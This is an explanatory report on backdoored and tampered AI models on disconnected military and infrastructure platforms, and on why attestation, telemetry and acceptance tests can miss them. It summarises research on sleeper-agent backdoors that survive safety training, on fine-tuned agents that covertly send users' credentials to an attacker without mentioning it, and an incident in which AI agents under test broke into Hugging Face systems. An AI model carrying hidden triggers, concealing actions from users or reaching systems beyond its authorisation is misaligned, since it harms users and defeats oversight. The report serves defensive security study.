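# Poisoned and tampered AI models on disconnected platforms, and how to check them before deployment

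## What is a pre-positioned model, and where can it be compromised?

A pre-positioned model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model that an operator loads onto a platform, such as a drone, a ship or a ground sensor, before its mission, and that runs there without fetching anything from outside. The platform is disconnected if it has no link, or too poor a link, to the systems that would normally supervise it. The model keeps working when the radio fails or an opponent jams it, but any fault in the model when it was loaded will also be present on the mission.

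A model of this kind consists mostly of its weights, the numbers that determine what it does. In training, a program runs many examples through the model, measures how far the outputs are from the desired ones, and adjusts the weights a little at a time to shrink the difference. Inference is the later use of the finished weights on new data. *Harnessing Edge AI to Strengthen National Security*, an article from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), explains that training takes place in data centres because it needs large datasets and a lot of computing power, while smaller specialised models can run on processors inside the device. An inspector who opens the finished file finds millions of numbers rather than readable instructions.

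An unmanned patrol boat might spend 30 days at sea, linked to shore only by a radio that carries 9.6 kilobits per second, enough for positions and short reports. Its cameras feed an image classifier, a model that assigns each picture to a category such as trawler, tanker or launch. The classifier's file is 50 MB and would take about eleven and a half hours to send over that link, even with nothing else on the channel. The boat's depot runs a language model that answers maintenance questions from technical manuals. Its seven billion weights, at two bytes each, take up 14 GB. The model sits behind an air gap, meaning that no physical connection joins its network to any other, and staff carry everything in by hand.

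The boat is an invented example of a real practice. In Ukraine, both sides have jammed communications links, and CSIS describes drones there that carry autonomy software on their own processors and coordinate routes and strike decisions when those links fail. China has staged large swarm demonstrations, though it is unclear how much of the processing happened on board. Energy utilities use local devices to optimise solar panels and batteries, and water operators have begun to install controllers that check flow, pressure and water quality on site. The utilities and water operators installed these systems for efficiency. A substation controller that could shut itself down safely while an attacker controls the wider network is still a proposal.

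### Degrees of disconnection

*Trust Mechanisms for Offline Generative AI at the Edge* (Feretzakis and Papaspyridis, 2026) divides deployments into five connectivity regimes, C0 to C4. The scheme is the paper's own proposal, not an established standard. It is useful because each regime determines how a new model or new data can reach the device.

| Regime | Connection | Where the model runs | How updates arrive |
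|---|---|---|---|
| C0, cloud-connected | Permanent broadband | In the cloud, or partly there | Continuously, from the provider |
| C1, edge-assisted | Cloud within reach, but speed or privacy favours local computing | On the device, with the cloud as a fallback | By frequent synchronisation |
| C2, offline-capable | Periodic | Entirely on the device | In scheduled windows |
| C3, disconnected with controlled updates | No routine two-way connection | Entirely on the device | As signed files, over controlled channels or on physical media |
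| C4, air-gapped | No physical connection to outside networks | Entirely on the device, with everything loaded beforehand | By hand, with verification before activation |

The depot belongs in C4. Adding a data diode, a gateway that lets data through in only one direction, would drop it to C3, because Feretzakis and Papaspyridis reserve "air-gapped" for networks where every transfer is manual. The boat is harder to place. Its two-way radio suggests C2, but C2 requires a link that can keep the device up to date, and this one can't practically carry a 50 MB file. For its classifier, the boat is in C3, since new versions reach it only in port, on a drive.

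At the top of the table, where the connection is permanent, the main threat is theft or intrusion over the network. In C3 and C4, the two researchers argue, the decisive risks are the supply chain for updates, removable media, insiders, and covert channels that leak data across the air gap. They based this ranking on judgement. Their experiment cut the software off from the network on a Raspberry Pi 5, a small hobbyist computer, but did not try to reproduce dishonest staff or infected drives. Still, their reasoning is hard to fault, because if everything enters by hand, an attacker has to reach the people who carry it in or the things they carry.

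### Who can change the classifier

More people have access to the boat's model than work at the depot. *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026), joint government guidance published in March by New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC-NZ), divides the supply chain into data, models, software, infrastructure and hardware, and third-party services, and treats each as a source of risk. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) lists poisoned data, hidden backdoors and malicious code among the threats. Following the classifier through its life shows where each of these threats could enter.

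A model can first be compromised during data collection, when the supplier gathers photographs of vessels from its own cameras, bought collections and public websites, and people label each one. Anyone who supplies, labels or stores the pictures can influence what the model learns, as can the owner of a vessel that appears in them. An ExecutiveGov article promoting a defence conference cites an example from the Modern War Institute at West Point, in which an adversary manipulates how its vehicles look in images later used to train a target-recognition system. Even more people can influence the depot's language model, because such models learn from public web text. The same article summarises a joint study by the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and the AI developer Anthropic, which found that 250 corrupted documents were enough to plant hidden behaviour in the language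 models tested, whatever the model's size.

Training turns the pictures into weights. The supplier's engineers control this step, along with the people who operate the rented computers and write the software libraries. A dishonest engineer is better placed than any outsider to tamper with the model. Major Aaron Conti, a US Army lawyer, wrote in the Lieber Institute's *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025) that attacking through an engineer secretly working inside an adversary's programme would be the hardest and riskiest method, but also the most likely to succeed.

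The boat's supplier started with a general image model published by another organisation, rather than with random numbers, and trained it further on a few thousand pictures of ships, a process called fine-tuning. The general model's publisher and everyone who contributed data or code to it therefore helped shape the boat's classifier, and the depot may not know any of their names.

Next the supplier compresses the model by quantisation so that it fits on the boat's small computer. Quantisation stores each weight at lower precision, here in one byte instead of four, which shrinks the file from 200 MB to 50 MB. Whoever runs the conversion, or wrote the tool that does it, can tamper with the model. The tampering is hard to spot because a legitimate conversion also changes nearly every number in the file.

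At approval, testers run the classifier on pictures whose contents they already know and approve it if it scores well enough. A corrupt tester can get a bad model approved without changing its weights, by manipulating the test pictures or the written record. Honest testers can also approve a bad model, because one with hidden behaviour may score the same as a clean model on every picture they have.

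A courier then carries the approved file to the depot on a drive. The courier or the person who prepared the drive can replace the file, and so can malicious software on the machine that scans the drive on arrival. A technician then takes the file from the depot to the boat on a second drive, because a cable, though quicker, would connect the boat's radio to the air-gapped network.

Once the weights are loaded, the boat's reports also depend on the program that runs the model, its settings, and the list that matches output numbers to labels such as "trawler". The technician can change any of these, and so can the companies that supply the program and the hardware. The reports can therefore be wrong even if the weights are exactly as the testers approved them.

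Few people can reach the boat once it is at sea. Someone who boards it, or who already controls software on it, can still alter the model, and a failing memory chip can corrupt it. People ashore are unlikely to notice the change because they receive short reports and never see the pictures behind them.

### Poisoning, tampering, deceptive inputs and error

Suppose the boat reports a smuggler's launch as a fishing boat. This error could have four different explanations, and people often use the word "hacked" for all of them.

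One way to compromise a model is poisoning, which means corrupting the training data or training process so that the finished model misbehaves. The platform then carries the supplier's genuine file, which was bad from the start. Another is tampering, in which someone alters a sound model, or the software or hardware that runs it, after training. Comparing the platform's file with the supplier's original can expose a swapped file, but it won't reveal poisoning because the original has the same flaw.

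In the third case, the model is sound and unaltered, but the smuggler has changed what the camera sees. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) calls this evasion and distinguishes it from poisoning in its March 2025 taxonomy (NIST, 2025). In NIST's example, nobody has tampered with a driverless car, but stray markings on the road mislead it and could send it into oncoming traffic.

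The last possible cause is ordinary error, with no attacker involved. The launch was far off, the sun was low, and the training pictures contained few launches of that shape. Such errors are common enough to hide the other three causes. When Feretzakis and Papaspyridis put 300 questions to an untampered language model with seven billion weights, it gave 105 substantive answers, 30 of them wrong by the benchmark's own labels. The test was hard because the model should have declined two thirds of the questions. The benchmark labels 100 of them as unanswerable from their source passage, and another 100 concerned articles that the researchers had kept out of the model's document collection. Still, a mechanic at the depot who gets another wrong answer from a model with a similar record has no particular reason to suspect sabotage.

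The depot's language model also raises a borderline case. It answers questions using passages it looks up in a stored collection of manuals, so a false manual can mislead it without any change to its weights. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis tested this with 30 questions that a three-billion-weight model had answered correctly. After they added false passages to the collection, the model got all 30 wrong, and 14 of its answers were the false ones they had planted. The update carried a valid signature, which shows who published it but not whether its contents are true. Researchers call this poisoning too, but for someone trying to find the fault it belongs with deceptive inputs, because retraining or replacing the model would not fix it.

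Poisoning and tampering can each do crude damage or install a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular condition, called the trigger, is met. Crude damage tends to be noticeable. ExecutiveGov cites research in which poisoning 3 per cent of the training data caused an 11 per cent drop in accuracy, which a competent test has a fair chance of catching. A backdoor is more selective. According to ExecutiveGov, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, a US government research agency, notes that an AI system with a backdoor behaves correctly until the adversary wants it to fail. For example, the boat's classifier might name every vessel correctly except those with a yellow square on the bow, which it labels "fishing boat". The yellow square is the trigger, and it would have no special effect on a sound classifier. Ordinary evasion differs from a backdoor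 because the deceptive picture exploits a weakness that nobody planted. A trigger can also be a circumstance, such as a date or a place.

### The public record

Security researchers have repeatedly confirmed malicious files on public model repositories. The best known is Hugging Face, where developers share models and datasets and a supplier might well look for a general image model to adapt. *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026), by the security company HiddenLayer, describes a case from May in which an entry imitated a genuine OpenAI release. The entry copied the release's description almost word for word and included a script that installed password-stealing software on Windows computers. It reached the top of the site's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer thinks that figure was almost certainly inflated,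 so it is not a reliable guide to the number of victims. The company also found six more entries under another account with nearly the same script. Hugging Face has since disabled access to the imitation (The Hacker News, 2026).

In that case the harm came from a loading script, and the weights played no part. The heise online report *Hugging Face* describes a similar case, in which the security company ReversingLabs found malicious files in a common storage format that can hold program code along with the weights. Opening one of these files gave the attacker remote control of the computer. Neither case involved a model that had learned to misbehave, but both matter to the depot because a file that takes over a technician's computer when opened can then alter any model stored there.

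The Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites and social media accounts, is closer to actual poisoning. ExecutiveGov cites a study in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that describes the network as a coordinated attempt to make AI models repeat Russian propaganda, and later research by the Atlantic Council found popular chatbots citing its domains. This is firm evidence of an attempt but weaker evidence that any model's weights changed, because a chatbot that cites a website may have looked it up while answering.

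Over a weekend in July 2026, AI agents broke into part of Hugging Face's production systems. OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its own models were responsible and that it had been testing their hacking ability at the time (Fortune, 2026). Anyone who had downloaded a model from the site needed to know whether the agents had altered the files it hosts. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July, reported "no evidence of tampering" with public models, datasets or Spaces (user-hosted applications). The company made a stronger claim about its container images and published software packages, which it said it had verified as clean. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) attributed the finding on tampering to the company.

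According to Metz and Stone in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*, OpenAI later acknowledged in an August report that the agents had obtained credentials for code repositories and other systems, and had downloaded source code. Hugging Face's further review found no unauthorised code change or package that had shipped to users. Dubach's personal blog post, *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, sensibly points out that the absence of a bad package does not establish that the intruders could not have made one. There is therefore no evidence that hosted models were changed, though this finding rests on Hugging Face's own review.

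The main concern is a covertly backdoored model on a fielded disconnected platform, but no public report up to October 2026 confirms one. In an article for the Lieber Institute, however, Conti urges the United States to poison its adversaries' military AI and treats a dormant backdoor as the ultimate goal. He also warns that American systems are vulnerable to the same attacks because they rely on open-source, commercial and foreign data. He was writing in a personal capacity and reported no actual operation.

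The lack of confirmed backdoors in model weights offers little reassurance, because the confirmed cases are the kind that ordinary security tools are good at finding. Password-stealing software contacts a server and starts programs on monitored computers. A backdoor in a set of weights does neither, and the model on the boat is 30 days from the nearest analyst.

For a backdoor on the boat to become public, the trigger has to occur, someone has to notice the wrong report, an investigator has to trace it to the model rather than to glare or a dirty lens, and the owner, perhaps a navy, has to publish. If each of these has an even chance, independent of the others, a real case comes to light one time in sixteen. An analyst who starts with a 10 per cent belief that such a model is in service somewhere should then lower it to about 9.4 per cent after hearing of no case. If real cases came to light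 nine times in ten, hearing of none would lower it to about 1.1 per cent. The numbers are only illustrative, but the two results differ only because of how likely a real case is to be detected and published.

The lack of reported attacks is no reason to raise the analyst's 10 per cent estimate either, since we would also see no reports if nobody had ever tried. The case for checking the boat's classifier has to rest on how many people can reach it and how much harm a wrong report would do.

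## What does remote validation do, and why does disconnection remove it?

Remote validation means checking a deployed model from outside, using the state its platform reports or the model's behaviour. An operator with a permanent link can do this in five ways: watch the platform's telemetry for odd readings, compare reports from many platforms at one centre, test the model against a reference copy, request signed proof from the hardware of what it has loaded, and withdraw a version that turns out to be bad. All five require data to cross the link, though the amount and direction vary considerably.

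Campbell (2026), in *Tactical Edge Triad Architecture*, compares what ordinary security designs assume about the link with what military platforms in the field have.

| Element | Assumption with a connection | Reality without one |
|---|---|---|
| Cryptography | Bandwidth for larger keys and signatures | Links of a few kilobits per second |
| Identity checks | Continuous verification by a central service | No connection for authentication |
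| AI security | Monitoring and governance from the cloud | No cloud access for validation |
| Approval of decisions | Several parties agree in real time | A single isolated platform |
| Observation | A live feed to security staff | No telemetry path, or delayed visibility |

In a separate list of threats, Campbell says false sensor signals are harder to detect because there is "no cloud correlation", and AI manipulation is worse because there is "no remote model validation". The entry for model poisoning reads "compromised models undetected". These are one author's judgements about a design that nobody has yet built, in a preprint that has not been peer reviewed. Campbell offers no measurements of how often disconnected platforms miss a compromise. The comparison is plausible, but the patrol boat still has a poor link, so it loses only some of these checks.

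### Telemetry and alerts

Telemetry is the stream of measurements a platform sends to its operators. For the boat's classifier, it might include the number of vessels in each category, the confidence score for each answer, the brightness of the pictures and how many times the program has restarted. Nearly all of this traffic runs from the boat to the shore, where software compares the figures with their usual range and alerts someone if, for example, the share of fishing boats doubles in a week. A summary of a few hundred bytes an hour would be enough for this comparison.

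Without the link, the alert comes late or not at all. Andreas Hellander, chief executive of the defence software company Scaleout, explains in TechRadar's *Resilience comes from designing for disconnection, not assuming more connectivity* that a disconnected device in Scaleout's system keeps running the last approved model and stores its detections and telemetry until a link returns. Nobody ashore can use those records to correct a report while the mission is under way. Hellander is describing his own company's product, but any sensible design would do much the same.

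Telemetry is best at revealing changes in averages, so a backdoor that mislabels one launch in a month will hardly change any of the figures on the operator's screen.

### Cloud correlation

Cloud correlation means comparing reports from many platforms at one centre to find faults that no single platform could recognise. The platforms send their reports, preferably with the images they are based on, and the centre sends back a warning if it finds a fault.

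If someone has tampered with the model on one boat, its figures may drift away from those of the other boats. A poisoned model is harder to find by comparing boats, because they all carry the same fault and their figures match. The centre can still benefit from pooling rare events across the boats.

Suppose that a boat encounters the trigger, the yellow square on the bow, once every 1,000 days at sea on average. A connected fleet of 200 boats would then encounter it about once every five days, or six times in 30 days. A single boat on a 30-day mission averages 0.03 encounters, so its chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−0.03), or about 3 per cent. If it does encounter the trigger, its record shows one launch reported as a fishing boat, which looks like an ordinary error.

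The six events help only if analysts can pick them out from the fleet's ordinary errors. If each boat sees 40 vessels a day and gets 2 per cent of them wrong, the fleet makes 160 ordinary errors a day and 4,800 in 30 days. Analysts would first have to learn that the six reports were wrong, perhaps from a boarding party or another sensor, and then notice that the pictures share a yellow square, which the short reports wouldn't show. A connected fleet therefore has a fair chance of finding the backdoor but no guarantee, while the owner of a lone boat has at best one example and nothing to compare it with.

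The calculation also assumes that triggers appear at random. A smuggler who needs only one safe passage could show the yellow square to one boat once, and the size of the fleet would then make little difference.

### Comparison with a reference copy

The operator can also keep a copy of the approved model ashore and check that the deployed model gives the same answers. Either the operator sends test inputs from shore and the platform returns its answers, or the platform sends its own inputs along with its answers.

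Much of the research on this exists because customers who pay to use a language model over the internet can't see which model the provider is running. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) cites an earlier audit in which a third of the tested services offering Llama models deviated from the published reference weights.

In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested several ways to detect a provider that secretly substitutes a cheaper model. They trained programs to tell an original model's text from its quantised version's. The programs were right 48 to 52 per cent of the time, no better than guessing, although the same set-up had distinguished between different models with about 98 per cent accuracy in earlier work.

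The team also ran a statistical test that compares two sets of answers. On smaller models, it detected the quantised substitute in fewer than 20 per cent of trials, and usually in about 5 per cent, which was the false-alarm rate the team had set. It did better on larger models but lost power when only a fifth of the answers came from the substitute. A careful cheat could also recognise the auditor's questions and send only those to the genuine model.

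*API-TAIL* (2026) likewise treats rare substitution as the hard case. It adds that honest providers choose different settings for the same model, so different answers do not prove dishonesty. A backdoor resembles an extreme case of rare substitution, because the model behaves differently only when the trigger is present.

The boat's classifier is easier to compare with a reference copy than a language model is, because it returns one category per picture and two intact copies on similar hardware should nearly always agree. But the comparison covers only the pictures tested. If tampering has changed the answer for one picture in 10,000, a test of 720 random pictures, one for each hour of the mission, has about a 7 per cent chance of including an affected picture. The comparison would not expose poisoning, however many pictures were tested, because the reference copy is poisoned too.

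Without a link, the operator can't make the comparison until the boat returns. Cai and colleagues suggest protected hardware as a stronger way to prove which model is running, since it doesn't depend on guessing the model from its answers.

### Remote attestation

Attestation is signed evidence from protected hardware of what software and data a device has loaded. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet, published a general architecture for it as RFC 9334. In that document, Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, define three main roles:

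- The **attester** is the device that produces the evidence, here the boat's computer.
- The **verifier** is the system that judges the evidence, such as a server ashore.
- The **relying party** acts on the verdict. For the boat, this is the command centre that decides whether to trust its reports.

The verifier needs reference values and an endorsement in advance. The reference values here are the approved files' hashes, short fingerprints that change when any bit of a file changes. The endorsement is a signed statement from the hardware's manufacturer that the hardware can measure software and protect its signing key.

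The boat collects its evidence as it starts up. In an example from Birkholz and colleagues, code in read-only memory measures the next program, the bootloader, before running it, and the bootloader then measures the core of the operating system. Designers can extend this chain so that the operating system hashes the classifier's file before loading it. Without that step, the evidence covers the boat's system software but not the model.

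Birkholz, Eckel and colleagues (2026), in *Reference Interaction Models for Remote Attestation Procedures*, a draft IETF standard, set out the exchange that follows:

1. The verifier sends the boat a nonce, a random number that nobody could practically guess.
2. Protected hardware on the boat signs the nonce together with the hashes, and the boat sends the result ashore.
3. The verifier checks the signature, confirms that the nonce is the one it sent, and compares the hashes with its reference values.
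4. The command centre receives the verdict and decides what to do with the boat's reports.

The nonce stops an intruder from replaying old evidence. Someone who replaced the classifier on day 10 could otherwise resend the evidence from day 1, which still has a valid signature. The verifier rejects that evidence because its nonce is old.

A fresh nonce shows when the hardware signed the evidence, but not when the device took the measurements in it. The RFC notes that a device may measure its software at start-up and store the values until it has a connection and a nonce. If the boat started on day 1 and answers a challenge on day 20, its reply may describe only what it loaded on day 1 and omit any later change in memory.

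In attestation, a device receives a fresh challenge and sends back evidence. Both messages are small, but a disconnected device cannot exchange them. Birkholz and colleagues list an unreachable verifier as one way attestation can fail. By default, their relying party treats a device as non-compliant until it receives a satisfactory result.

A command centre that followed this rule strictly would discard the reports from every jammed boat. It would more likely use what the RFC calls the passport model, in which the device receives a signed verdict and presents it later. The boat could get the verdict at the depot and present it for 30 days, but the verdict would cover only the boat's condition on departure.

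### Revocation and recall

Revocation withdraws approval from a version of the model, and recall means bringing in the affected platforms or replacing their files. Both begin with a message from the shore. If the supplier discovers on day 12 that someone corrupted the classifier's training pictures, the depot can tell the boat to stop using the model by sending a signed order of a few kilobytes, which takes seconds.

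The replacement is harder to send because the file is so large. The boat might stop using the bad model as soon as the order arrives and then have no classifier for the remaining 18 days, unless it carries an older version that the supplier did not train on the same pictures. If the order can't get through, the boat keeps using a model that everyone ashore knows is bad. An expiry date stored with the file could eventually disable the model, but not on the day the supplier finds the problem. At the air-gapped depot, the order has to wait for the next courier.

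### What fits through the boat's link

Campbell uses 9.6 kilobits per second as a representative rate for high-frequency radio, which works over long distances. At that rate the boat can send 1,200 bytes a second. The times below assume that nothing else uses the channel and that every message arrives on the first attempt.

| Item | Size | Time at 9.6 kbit/s |
|---|---|---|
| Hash | 32 bytes | 27 milliseconds |
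| Short sensor report with a conventional signature | 123 bytes | 0.1 seconds |
| The same kind of report with a quantum-resistant signature | 3,428 bytes | 2.9 seconds |
| One camera picture | 200 KB | 2 minutes 47 seconds |
| The boat's classifier | 50 MB | 11.6 hours |
| The depot's language model | 14 GB | 135 days |

The sizes of the two reports come from Campbell's worked example. Nearly all the difference between them is a 3,309-byte signature designed to withstand future quantum computers. Even with a signature of that size, a reply from the boat containing one hash and the challenge's nonce would take less than three seconds, so the shore can check many times a day which file the boat loaded.

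A poor link can carry proof of a model's identity but little evidence of its behaviour, which takes far more data. A camera that takes one picture a second produces 86,400 a day, and the link could carry 518 of them, or 0.6 per cent. It would be better to send one picture for each of 40 reported vessels, which would take a little under two hours a day. An analyst could then catch a launch that the classifier had labelled as a fishing boat. But the sample would leave out any vessel the classifier failed to report, and two hours of transmission a day would help an opponent find the boat sending the pictures.

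On a worse link, even proving identity is slow. The most isolated platforms Campbell describes are ground sensors that spend days or weeks with only occasional contact at a few bits per second. At 10 bits per second, the same signed reply would take about 45 minutes to send.

### Why there may be no link

The cause of the disconnection often determines which direction fails. Jamming overpowers the signal at the receiver, so a jammer close to the boat can block challenges and revocation orders while the shore still receives the boat's reports.

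Under radio silence, the boat can listen but must not transmit, because a transmission may reveal its position. Hellander mentions the same problem with satellite terminals, which can create an electronic signature. A silent boat can still receive an order to stop using its model, but it can't send telemetry or answer a challenge.

Physical limits cause other gaps in contact. Radio waves travel only a short distance through seawater, so an underwater vehicle has to surface, raise an antenna or use a slow acoustic link to communicate. A satellite in low orbit passes over a given ground station for a few minutes at a time. Its operator knows when the next pass will come and can schedule a challenge for it, but the owner of a jammed boat has to wait until the link returns.

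The rules that protect classified data forbid staff from joining the networks, even where a fast connection may be available. According to Hellander, moving large or classified datasets may be "slow, prohibited or impossible". The depot could still place a verifier on its own side of the air gap to challenge the machine that runs the language model, but it would then have to trust whoever maintains both machines.

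Some owners prefer to be disconnected, and give up outside checks for reasons that have little to do with bandwidth. Scaleout's platform can run on an air-gapped network and needs no licence check with the company, because dependence on a distant supplier can become a weakness. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis write that data-protection and AI regulation encourages organisations to keep their models on their own premises.

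### How far the claim holds

Disconnection removes remote validation completely only if no data ever crosses the gap. A few seconds of two-way contact a day would let the boat answer a verifier's challenge. *Time-Based Uni-Directional Attestation* (Fuchs, Birkholz and colleagues, 2022) describes a method that needs no challenge. The device ties its evidence to signed timestamps from a trusted source, and the verifier can examine it later, including evidence of past states. The evidence can also pass through a one-way gateway.

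The method tolerates a temporary loss of connection, but the device still has to obtain trustworthy timestamps. The draft by Fuchs and colleagues expired in January 2023 without becoming a standard, but the 2026 draft by Birkholz and colleagues still includes one-way attestation as one of its three models. For the boat, late evidence could help investigators work out when someone changed the classifier and which reports to distrust, but it would not help a patrol that had already acted on one of those reports.

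Even over a good link, remote attestation verifies only a model's bytes, not its behaviour. A connected boat with a poisoned classifier could pass every challenge for 30 days, because the reference value is the hash of the poisoned file. When a boat with a poisoned model loses its connection, the serious loss is therefore cloud correlation, which offers some chance of detecting the pattern. If someone tampered with the model after approval, the more serious loss is attestation, which could expose the altered file before the trigger ever appears.

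Disconnection also shuts out remote attackers, a benefit missing from Campbell's comparison. The AI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 needed a network to reach it. A link that delivers new models to 200 boats could also deliver a bad model to all of them. Attestation traffic can help an attacker too, since Birkholz and colleagues warn that an attacker who learns that a device runs weak firmware can target attacks better. An isolated boat avoids these dangers. Nobody can activate a backdoor on it by sending a message, although the yellow square still works because it reaches the classifier through the camera.

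## Why can a poisoned model pass its acceptance tests?

Before the patrol boat's classifier goes to the depot, testers run it on pictures whose contents they know and count the wrong answers. This acceptance test can miss a backdoor because the score depends only on the pictures in the test, and a backdoored model answers ordinary pictures correctly.

### How a model learns a backdoor

A training program relies entirely on labels to determine what each picture shows. Suppose that some of the supplier's pictures show launches with a yellow square on the bow, and that someone has labelled all of these "fishing boat". The model can best match all the labels by learning two rules: name each vessel by its appearance, but answer "fishing boat" whenever the square is there. Ordinary pictures have no yellow square, so the rules never conflict on them. The second rule therefore causes almost no errors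 on the correctly labelled pictures, and training on those pictures does little to weaken it.

Cruder poisoning, which plants no backdoor, worsens a model's performance in ways that testers can measure. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) trained language models on text with increasing proportions of corrupted data. The larger the proportion, the worse the models became at predicting clean text.

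Adding clean data can make a backdoor work better, so it is not a dependable fix. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that a small set of poisoned examples could fail to plant a backdoor on its own, yet succeed when mixed with clean examples of the same task and format. This happened in language models and in an image classifier. They attribute it to the poisoned examples being ambiguous by themselves. If every launch in the boat's training pictures had a yellow square and the label "fishing boat", the model might attach that label to all launches, and testers would notice. Adding clean pictures of launches without the square teaches the model to apply the false label only when the square is present.

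### The first demonstrations

The classic demonstration is *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), published when many users were already paying others to train their models. The researchers acted as a dishonest trainer and built a classifier for handwritten digits, then a more realistic example. Their backdoored networks matched the best available accuracy on the user's own training samples and on the validation samples the user would rely on for an acceptance test, but misbehaved on inputs the attacker chose.

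In January 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic published a study of "sleeper agents", language models in which they had deliberately planted backdoors. One trigger was the year stated in the prompt. The researchers then tested whether standard safety training would remove the hidden behaviour. According to the survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), the backdoors could survive fine-tuning on good answers, training on human ratings, and adversarial training, in which trainers provoke bad behaviour and train the model against it. In some cases, adversarial training taught the models to recognise their triggers more precisely, so they looked safer even though the backdoors remained.

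The study by Hubinger's team is good evidence that later training can fail to remove a backdoor. It doesn't show how easily an outsider could plant one, because the team had full control of the fine-tuning that planted these backdoors.

### The 250-document study

The figure of 250 corrupted documents comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025), a joint study by Anthropic and two British institutes. Earlier work had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training text, which would make larger models harder to poison because they learn from more text. The researchers tested this assumption by training 72 language models from scratch.

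The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion weights on about 20 tokens (word fragments) per weight. For the two smallest sizes, they also tried half and double that amount. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training text and trained every combination three times.

The researchers tried to make the models produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, a harmless behaviour that was easy to measure. They gave the models 300 passages with and without the phrase and compared the perplexity of the output, a measure of how unpredictable the text is. An increase of more than 50 meant noticeable degradation. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size by the end of training, but the text stayed coherent when the phrase was absent. With 100 documents, the attack failed. In the largest model, the 250 documents made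 up 0.00016 per cent of the training tokens.

Smaller experiments gave similar results for other behaviours. One backdoor made a model switch from English to German. Another, planted during fine-tuning, made a model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. The number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share of the data, even when the team increased the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000. The fine-tuned model performed about as well on standard benchmarks as one without the backdoor.

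*Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (2026) offers a possible mechanism, based on a single artificial neuron trained on partly poisoned data. It relates the poisoned fraction of the data, π, to the trigger strength an attack needs, α. If the neuron cannot learn to detect new patterns, α grows in proportion to π^(−1/2). If it can, α grows only as π^(−1/4). If extra clean data makes the poisoned fraction 10,000 times smaller, the trigger must be 100 times stronger in the first case but only 10 times stronger in the second. Accuracy on clean data does not fall. A single neuron is much simpler than a language model, so this result suggests a cause but does not prove it.

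The depot's language model has seven billion weights, which is within the range of sizes that Souly and colleagues tested. But they did not test whether a backdoor planted in the first stage of training would survive the later stages that turn a raw model into a safe assistant. When they continued training the language-switching model on clean text, the backdoor slowly weakened. Anthropic says in its account of the study that it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour. Earlier researchers found it harder to make models write insecure code or bypass their safety rules than to make them produce gibberish.

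### Harmful actions and later training

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (October 2026), Hu, Hu and colleagues trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights from scratch, then used clean data to turn each into an agent that issues commands on a computer. The backdoor made the agent download and run a program of the attacker's choice.

When poisoned text made up 0.1 per cent of the first training set, the backdoor survived all the later training. The more effective trigger was a type of file path that could occur naturally on the target's machines. With that trigger, the largest model issued the harmful command at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7 per cent of test requests, and in about half of single attempts. A rare string of characters, used as the trigger instead, succeeded at least once in 32 attempts for 10.5 per cent of requests.

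Ordinary tests did not reveal the poisoning. Before the later training, the largest poisoned models averaged 58.5 per cent on general benchmarks, compared with 58.3 per cent for a clean model. After that training, the poisoned models never issued the command on a standard set of 300 requests without a trigger.

The attack needed far more than 250 documents, however. A share of 0.1 per cent was roughly 500,000 documents in this experiment. With 250, the attack failed completely in all five runs, and with 2,500 the largest model issued the command for only 1.4 per cent of requests. The team trained only one model for each of these low-dose results, so the exact figures are uncertain. Even so, the results are evidence against assuming that 250 documents are enough to plant any behaviour an attacker might want.

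An attacker who controls the fine-tuning needs fewer examples. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned agents to behave normally until the system date reached a chosen year, and then to send the user's credentials to an attacker while doing the requested work. The agents did this on at least 99.6 per cent of requests with the trigger date, and didn't mention it in their replies to the user.

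The team also varied the numbers of clean and poisoned examples across 161 training runs. No backdoor took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even where they made up nearly half the data, and backdoors commonly succeeded at about 1,000. Near the threshold, the results depended heavily on chance. Four runs on the same mixture finished with backdoors that worked between 23 and 99.7 per cent of the time, but their training error was almost identical, so a supplier monitoring it would have had no warning.

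Pallakonda and colleagues report that their attack does not show up on standard benchmarks. The evidence is clearer for the larger of their two models, whose poisoned versions scored within a point of the original when averaged across 18 benchmarks. Poisoned versions of the smaller model scored about six points below the original, but on the task they had been fine-tuned for, they were as accurate as a version trained only on clean examples, at about 88 per cent.

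None of these counts is a safety threshold. *Pick Your Poison* (2026) reports that attack success ranged from 3 to 80 per cent depending on which examples were poisoned, even with the model, trigger, target behaviour and number of poisoned examples fixed. A supplier who tests its defences against randomly chosen poison could badly underestimate a careful attacker. The counts also come from language models, so the boat's supplier can't use them to work out how many poisoned pictures its classifier could tolerate.

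### What a clean test result shows

If a model fails on a fraction p of inputs, the chance that it passes n independent tests without a failure is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate still reasonably consistent with a clean result, statisticians set this chance to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate, p, is about 3/n. After 3,000 tests without a failure, the bound is 0.1 per cent.

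The same formula gives the chance that testing will encounter a trigger. If one input in a million carries the trigger, the chance that at least one of n tests contains it is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^n.

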